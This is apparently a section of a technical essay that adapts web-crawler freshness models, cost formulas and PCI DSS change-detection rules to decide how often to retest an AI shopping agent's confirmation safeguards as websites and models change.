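Cho (2001), in *Crawling the Web*, gives a stored page a freshness of 1 while it matches the live page and 0 once it doesn't, then averages this over time. In the same way, a safeguard result has a freshness of 1 for as long as a new test would give the same verdict. Suppose the tester reruns the shoe errand at regular intervals of length $I$. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that the latest result still holds after a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The average of that chance over the whole interval is

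$$F = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}.$$

If users buy at a steady rate, $F$ is the share of purchases that take place while the latest result is still right. It depends only on the product λI, so the interval can be expressed as a multiple of the half-life:

| Interval, in half-lives | Chance the result still holds when the next test falls due | Freshness |
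|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.34 |

Retesting once per half-life gives an average freshness of 0.72. The average is above 0.5 because the result is most reliable just after each test.

Regular spacing between tests matters too. Cho compares three ways to order the same number of visits to a list of pages, and the comparison also applies to a list of shops. If the tester visits every shop once per half-life, always in the same order, freshness is 0.72. If the tester shuffles the order each round, the gap between two tests of the same shop can be anything from almost nothing to twice the usual length, and freshness falls to 0.69. If the tester picks a shop at random each time, freshness falls to 0.59.

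### A result that should still hold at the next test

Average freshness is a lenient standard, because the risk builds up late in the interval. With one test per half-life, someone who buys shoes the day before the next test relies on a result that has only an even chance of still being right. A stricter rule is that the result must be at least 90% likely to hold when the next test falls due:

$$e^{-\lambda I} \ge 0.9, \quad\text{so}\quad I \le \frac{-\ln 0.9}{\lambda} = \frac{0.105}{\lambda} \approx 0.15\,t_{1/2}.$$

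The table applies this rule to three of the half-lives from earlier sections. The last column shows the longer intervals that would be enough to keep average freshness at 0.9:

| Where the half-life comes from | Half-life | Interval for a 90% chance at the next test | Interval for an average freshness of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's extraction rules | 35 days | 5 days | 11 days |
| Mind2Web tasks that became invalid or had an outdated path | 2 years | 111 days | 226 days |
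| Mind2Web tasks that expired completely | 5.3 years | 294 days | 600 days |

The 35-day figure suits a safeguard that finds the payment button by a fixed rule. The other two figures are closer to what a model that reads the page would face, though neither measures safeguards. All three count harmless changes, so a tester who can estimate the effective hazard rate should use that rate instead. The invented example in the previous section had a half-life of 35 months, which gives a retest interval of about five months.

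The choice of 90% is a judgment, and the interval is sensitive to it. With a two-year half-life, a 95% rule means a test every 54 days, and an 80% rule means one every 235 days.

When a result lapses between two tests, it goes unnoticed for about half the interval on average. With a 111-day interval, that is about eight weeks, during which a user who shops weekly would make about eight purchases.

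### Many sites at once

The intervals above are for one site. When a claim covers several sites, the hazards add up, as they did for the 50 shops in the first section:

$$\lambda_{\text{all}} = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n.$$

Suppose a safeguard evaluation covers 15 sites, as WebVoyager does, and each result has a half-life of two years. If the sites change independently, the chance that all 15 results still hold falls to 50% after about 49 days. Keeping that chance at 90% or higher would require a test every week.

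If the tester instead retests every 111 days, each result has a 90% chance of holding until the next round, but the chance that all 15 hold is only 21%. On average, one or two will have lapsed by then, which may matter little for an average score but invalidates the claim that the agent asks on every site on the list.

The fastest-changing sites contribute most of the total hazard. If three of the 15 sites have a half-life of 35 days and the other twelve have a half-life of two years, the half-life for the whole set is about ten days, and the three fast sites account for 84% of the hazard. Retesting those three more often, or taking them off the list, would help far more than extra tests of the other twelve.

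Shared e-commerce platforms, by contrast, lengthen the half-life of the set. If the 15 shops run on three platforms and change only when a platform does, only three hazard rates are added together. With a two-year half-life for each platform, the half-life for the set is about eight months. But one platform update could invalidate five results on the same day.

### Estimating a site's own rate

All these intervals depend on λ, which a tester can estimate by saving a shop's checkout every month and comparing each copy with the previous one. Dividing the number of changes found by the number of months underestimates λ because, as in the weekly crawls, several changes between two visits count as one.

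The error grows as the visits get further apart. Cho calculates that a page that changes once a week on average appears to change at less than half its true rate if it is visited every two weeks. To keep the error below 10%, the visits have to be about five times as frequent as the changes.

His corrected estimator works from the visits that found no change. With $n$ visits, of which $u$ found the page unchanged, the usual conversion gives a rate $r$ of $-\ln(u/n)$ per visit interval. This fails when every visit finds a change, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Cho therefore adds a half to both numbers, a value he chose because it makes the remaining bias as small as possible:

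$$\hat r = -\ln\!\left(\frac{u+0.5}{n+0.5}\right).$$

Suppose the tester finds 3 changes in 12 monthly checks of the shoe shop's checkout. Then $u$ is 9, and the estimated rate is −ln(9.5/12.5), or about 0.27 changes a month, compared with 0.25 from simple division. The half-life is about two and a half months, and the 90% rule gives an interval of 12 days.

The correction is small here, and the uncertainty from having only three changes is much larger. A standard 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 12 is about 5% to 57%, so the half-life could be anywhere from 25 days to a year, and the retest interval anywhere from four days to eight weeks.

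A year without any changes also doesn't prove that a page is stable. The estimator gives a rate of zero and an infinite half-life, but a page with a half-life of only 2.8 months would still have a 5% chance of staying unchanged for twelve months. For pages that have never changed, Cho and Garcia-Molina suggest using the total time observed so far as the average time between changes, according to Grimes, Ford and Tassone in *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh*. For the shop, that gives an average of 12 months and a half-life of about eight months.

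Testers often can't keep to a monthly schedule. For irregular visits, Cho chooses the λ that makes the observed pattern most likely. If $c_i$ are the lengths of the gaps in which the page changed and $u_j$ the lengths of those in which it didn't, this λ satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{e^{\lambda c_i}-1} = \sum_j u_j.$$

In his example, checks find a change after gaps of 6 and 3 hours and no change after gaps of 4 and 7 hours. This gives an estimate of 2.67 changes in 20 hours, while a simple count gives 2. The formula works in any unit, so if the gaps were in months, λ would be 0.13 a month and the half-life about five months. A change found after a short gap raises the estimate more than one found after a long gap, because even a page that changes only occasionally will probably have changed by the end of a long gap.

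Estimating a rate of change and keeping test results fresh work best on different schedules. Cho finds that a fixed number of visits gives the most precise estimate when the visits are about one and a half average change periods apart. After that long, a safeguard result would have only a 22% chance of still holding. It makes sense to estimate the rate with frequent automatic comparisons of the checkout page and to run full safeguard tests on the schedule that rate implies.

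### Sharing a fixed number of tests

A tester with limited time has to decide which sites to retest most often. Cho proves that testing every site equally often gives average freshness at least as high as testing in proportion to the rate of change, where a shop that changes twice as often gets twice as many tests.

In his simplest example, the crawler can make one visit a day to either of two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. If it visits the slow page halfway through the day, there is an even chance that the page has already changed, in which case the copy stays current for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day. By the same reasoning, a visit to the fast page gains only 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again, so the crawler should visit the slow page.

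The general proof depends on the shape of the freshness curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off as the rate of change rises. Under proportional testing, λI is the same for every site, so each site has the freshness of a site that changes at the average rate. Under equal testing, the slow sites gain more freshness than the fast sites lose, because the curve is steeper at low rates.

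Cho also applied both policies to the change rates from his crawl with Garcia-Molina, assuming a collection of 100 million pages and enough capacity to fetch each one once a month on average. Proportional visits gave a freshness of 0.12, equal visits 0.57, and the best possible allocation 0.62. Proportional visits did badly because they were overwhelmingly to pages that change daily, whose copies went out of date almost at once.

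The best allocation can leave some pages unvisited. In an example with five pages that change one to five times a day, and five visits a day to share, the best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits, with none for the page that changes fastest. Equal testing comes fairly close to the best allocation in the crawl data, and the tester doesn't need to know any of the rates.

The result assumes that a stale copy is equally bad on every page. That is a poor assumption for safeguards, because an agent that fails to ask at a payment page costs the user money, while one that fails to ask before reserving a library book causes a small nuisance. Suppose a tester can run 12 tests a year on a ticket shop, whose result lapses nine times a year on average, and a library catalog, whose result lapses once:

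| Allocation | Tests at the ticket shop | Tests at the library | Freshness, ticket shop | Freshness, library | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Proportional | 10.8 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Equal testing has the better unweighted average. If a stale result at the ticket shop does ten times as much harm as one at the library, the weighted average is 0.55 for equal testing and 0.68 for proportional testing. In this example, proportional testing becomes the better policy once a stale result at the ticket shop is about one and a half times as harmful.

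Cho covers this case by giving each page a weight. In his example, two groups each contain pages that change one, two and three times a day, and pages in the second group have double the weight. The page that changes three times a day gets no visits in the first group but 1.62 a day in the second, more than any other page. Weighting can therefore reverse the advice for a particular page, although a page that changes fast enough will still get no visits.

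A crawler has little choice but to retain a page even if it can't keep its copy current, whereas an agent's developer can restrict the agent. If a payment site changes too fast for any practical retesting schedule, the developer can make the agent ask before every click there, as Chrome does for sites on its fixed list, or keep the agent off the site.

### The price of a test and the price of a stale result

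Grimes and colleagues, who worked at Google, put costs into the same model. Let $C_t$ be the cost of one test and $C_s$ the cost of relying on a stale result for one day. The average cost per day is then

$$C(I) = C_s\,(1-F) + \frac{C_t}{I}.$$

A longer interval raises the first term, the cost of staleness, and lowers the second, the cost of fetching. In their example, a page changes every 24 hours on average, and fetching it costs as much as an hour of staleness. The interval with the lowest total cost is about a third of the change period, or eight hours. If an hour of staleness costs four times as much as a fetch, the best interval falls to about 0.15 of the change period. If a fetch costs at least as much as staleness over an average change period, fetching the page again is never worth it.

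For pages that change slowly, Grimes and colleagues derive a simple approximation:

$$I \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_t}{\lambda\,C_s}}.$$

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 purchases a day at the shoe shop. A lapsed safeguard leads to one unwanted order in every hundred, and each costs $5 to return, so a stale result costs $50 a day. If a test costs $100 and the half-life is two years, the best interval is about 65 days. If the half-life is six months, the best interval is a little over a month, because quartering the half-life only halves the interval.

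If there are ten purchases a day and the other numbers stay the same, the best interval is more than two years. Under the cost model, safeguards are therefore tested much less often on small shops than on large ones, although each purchase is just as likely to go wrong once the safeguard has lapsed. A developer who wants the same assurance for every user would prefer the 90% rule.

The two rules also respond differently to the half-life. For a half-life of two years they give the same interval if a test costs as much as five and a half days of staleness. With that cost ratio, the intervals for the three half-lives are:

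| Half-life | 90% rule | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 5 days | 28 days |
| 2 years | 111 days | 111 days |
| 5.3 years | 294 days | 178 days |

Compared with the 90% rule, the lowest-cost rule tests fast-changing sites much less often and slow-changing sites more often. This resembles Cho's result and depends on the same assumption, that a day of staleness costs the same at every site.

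Grimes and colleagues also simulated a crawler that must estimate each page's rate of change as it runs. It performed worse than a crawler given the rates from the start, and nearly all of the gap arose in the first 1,500 hours, or about 60 change periods. During the first 1,000 hours, 9.1% of the intervals left a page stale for longer than is possible with a known rate. That share fell to 3.8% over 12,000 hours.

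A checkout that changes once a year will never go through 60 change periods, so a tester will always be in the uncertain early phase. Grimes and colleagues suggest choosing shorter intervals to limit the risk of very stale pages. They also start each new page with a guess at its rate of change, based on a sample of 10,000 other pages. A tester could start each new shop with the average rate of the shops already on the list.

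### Refresh schedules in ChurnBench

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, September 2026) reports that "refresh scheduling, not cache age" governs how often an AI agent gives outdated answers. This seems to contradict the formulas.

Their agent answers questions about an invented company's software licenses from stored copies of the company's data. A simulator generates hires, departures, price changes and contract renewals day by day and records each event, so the researchers can work out the right answer for any date. The copies of user accounts and license assignments refresh daily, prices weekly, and contract terms every 30 days. A wrong answer counts as a freshness error if it would have been right when the data was copied.

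The researchers asked 180 questions with the scheduled refresh switched on and again with it off. The copies dated originally from one day or 28 days before the questions:

| Scheduled refresh | Freshness errors, copies first built 1 day earlier | Freshness errors, copies first built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| On | 7 | 4 |
| Off | 7 | 45 |

The claim partly follows from the design: scheduled refresh replaces the copies, so few of them are really 28 days old when the agent reads them. The 45 errors show that the time since the last refresh still matters a great deal.

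For safeguard tests, the date of the latest test at each site is therefore useful, while the date of the first evaluation is of very little use. Singh and colleagues recommend recording this latest date for each kind of data, after finding that their count of expired copies was zero whether refresh was on or off.

The errors fit the formula well. With refresh on and copies first built 28 days earlier, all four errors involved prices. Copies of contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because only 27 renewals took place in the simulation. Switching refresh off added 15 errors about user accounts and 10 about assignments, both of which change quickly. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on the product of the refresh interval and the rate of change, which is the λI in Cho's formula. They advise setting each schedule from measured rates instead of intuition about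 which data seem important.

The experiment used one model and one kind of business, and the counts of four and seven are too small to tell apart. It also concerns stored facts, so the elevenfold increase in errors can't be used to estimate how much more often an untested safeguard that reads the live page would fail.

### When the model changes

A safeguard result also stops being valid when the developer replaces the model, even if every website stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, as Reuters reported, 60 days after Opus 5. That gap is much shorter than most of the site-based intervals above, though one gap is not an average.

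If the tester knows when the model changes, it is best to retest that day and count each site's interval from there. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days. Under the 90% rule, a site with a two-year half-life needs no test in between, because its result still has a 94% chance of holding on day 60. A site with a 35-day half-life needs about 11 more tests before the next model arrives. For the set of 15 sites with two-year half-lives, the chance that every result lasts until the next model is 43%, so the tester still needs tests in between to make a promise about the whole set.

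A tester outside the company may not learn of every change, especially a small update that keeps the model's name. The unannounced replacement then works like another hazard:

$$\lambda_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{site}} + \lambda_{\text{model}} \times p,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a replacement alters the result. If unannounced updates come every 60 days on average and always matter, the half-life of a result at the two-year site drops to 39 days, and the retest interval to six. If only one update in ten matters, the half-life is about nine months and the interval 40 days.

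No one has published a value for $p$. OpenAI's average confirmation scores stayed at 93% or 94% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, but there could still be many pages where one model asks for confirmation and its successor doesn't. A developer can also rewrite the confirmation policy without changing the model, and that should prompt a retest too.

### A weekly rule for payment pages

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a set of security rules for businesses that handle card payments, already sets a fixed schedule for checking payment pages. Criminals sometimes add a script to a shop's payment page that copies card numbers as customers type them. Under Requirement 11.6.1, shops must use software that detects unauthorized changes to the page and alerts their staff.

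Under the requirement's text in Cloudaware's *11.6.1 A change- and tamper-detection mechanism is deployed*, the software must check the page at least weekly, or at a frequency the business sets through a formal risk analysis. The standard defines weekly as at least once every seven days, according to WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements*. The council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* describes the e-commerce requirements as taking effect after March 31, 2025.

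Under the 90% rule, a weekly check would suit a half-life of about 46 days. This is close, probably by coincidence, to the six-week half-life for drastic restructuring on the busiest sites in Dontcheva and colleagues' study. The weekly check is meant to catch thieves, and every day of delay exposes more card numbers, however rarely the page changes. The same reasoning would favor a short interval at any site where a failed safeguard harms many users a day.

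The check covers scripts and certain security headers, which are instructions the server sends with the page, but a safeguard tester cares about other parts of the page. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) excludes HTML and style sheets from its definition of a script, so a shop could relabel its "Pay" button in the HTML without triggering an alert. Earlier wording, which SECURITM reproduces, covered "the contents of payment pages" and was closer to what a tester needs. The software also ignores changes the shop has approved, including redesigns, and its alerts go to the shop's staff, not the agent's developer.

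Still, safeguard testers could borrow the method. The software examines the page as the customer's browser receives it, including anything scripts have added, and it runs often because each check takes few resources. A tester could compare the words, buttons and steps of each checkout every week and run the full safeguard evaluation only when something relevant has changed.

Full tests would still be necessary, because the weekly comparison will miss some changes, such as a new sentence in the small print. The share of relevant changes it would catch is unknown. If it caught nine out of ten, missed changes would occur at a tenth of the original rate, so a half-life of 35 days would become 350 days, and the interval between scheduled full tests would rise from 5 days to 53. The changes it did catch could still go unnoticed for up to a week.

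### Intervals by kind of site

The table summarizes the evidence for five kinds of site. A cell is "measured" if a study observed that quantity on that kind of site, and "inferred" if the value comes from other sites or from a calculation. The page-change times come from the hourly crawl of 2007 and leave out pages that never changed. The third column is based on the studies of extraction rules and page structure, and the fourth mainly on the lost Mind2Web tasks. The intervals follow from the 90% rule.

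| Kind of site | Average time between page changes | How long markup or structure lasts | Half-life of a safeguard result | Retest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 33 hours (measured) | 8 and 22 months for two rules on CNN's site (measured) | 2 to 5.3 years (inferred) | 111 to 294 days (inferred) |
| Retail | 126 hours, from .com pages of all kinds (inferred) | half-life of 6 weeks, from the busiest sites of all kinds (inferred) | 6 weeks to 2 years (inferred) | 6 to 111 days (inferred) |
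| Travel booking | unknown | unknown | 6 weeks to 2 years, borrowed from retail (inferred) | 6 to 111 days (inferred) |
| Government | 169 hours, from .gov pages (measured) | unknown | 2 to 5.3 years (inferred) | 111 to 294 days (inferred) |
| Reference | unknown | half-life of 9 months for robust rules on IMDb (inferred) | 2 to 5.3 years (inferred) | 111 to 294 days (inferred) |

The two right-hand columns contain no measured values. They apply to safeguards that read the page. A safeguard that depends on a stored path or element id could need a test every few days on any of these sites. If the interval is longer than the time between model releases, the safeguard will need a retest when the next model is released, before the interval ends.

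News pages change often, but they are in the slower retesting group because agents seldom do anything there that is hard to undo. A newspaper's subscription page takes payments, so it belongs with retail.

The shorter half-life for retail and travel is based on a guess, possibly too pessimistic, that shops and booking sites rework their payment steps as often as the busiest sites rework their structure. For travel there is almost no evidence either way, because no one has counted changes to the booking steps separately from losses with other causes, such as dates that have passed.

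The retail range is so wide that a small study could narrow it. A tester could save 50 checkouts, compare them a month later and count only changes to the buttons, their wording and the order of steps. About 20 of the 50 will have changed if the half-life is six weeks, but only one or two if it is two years.
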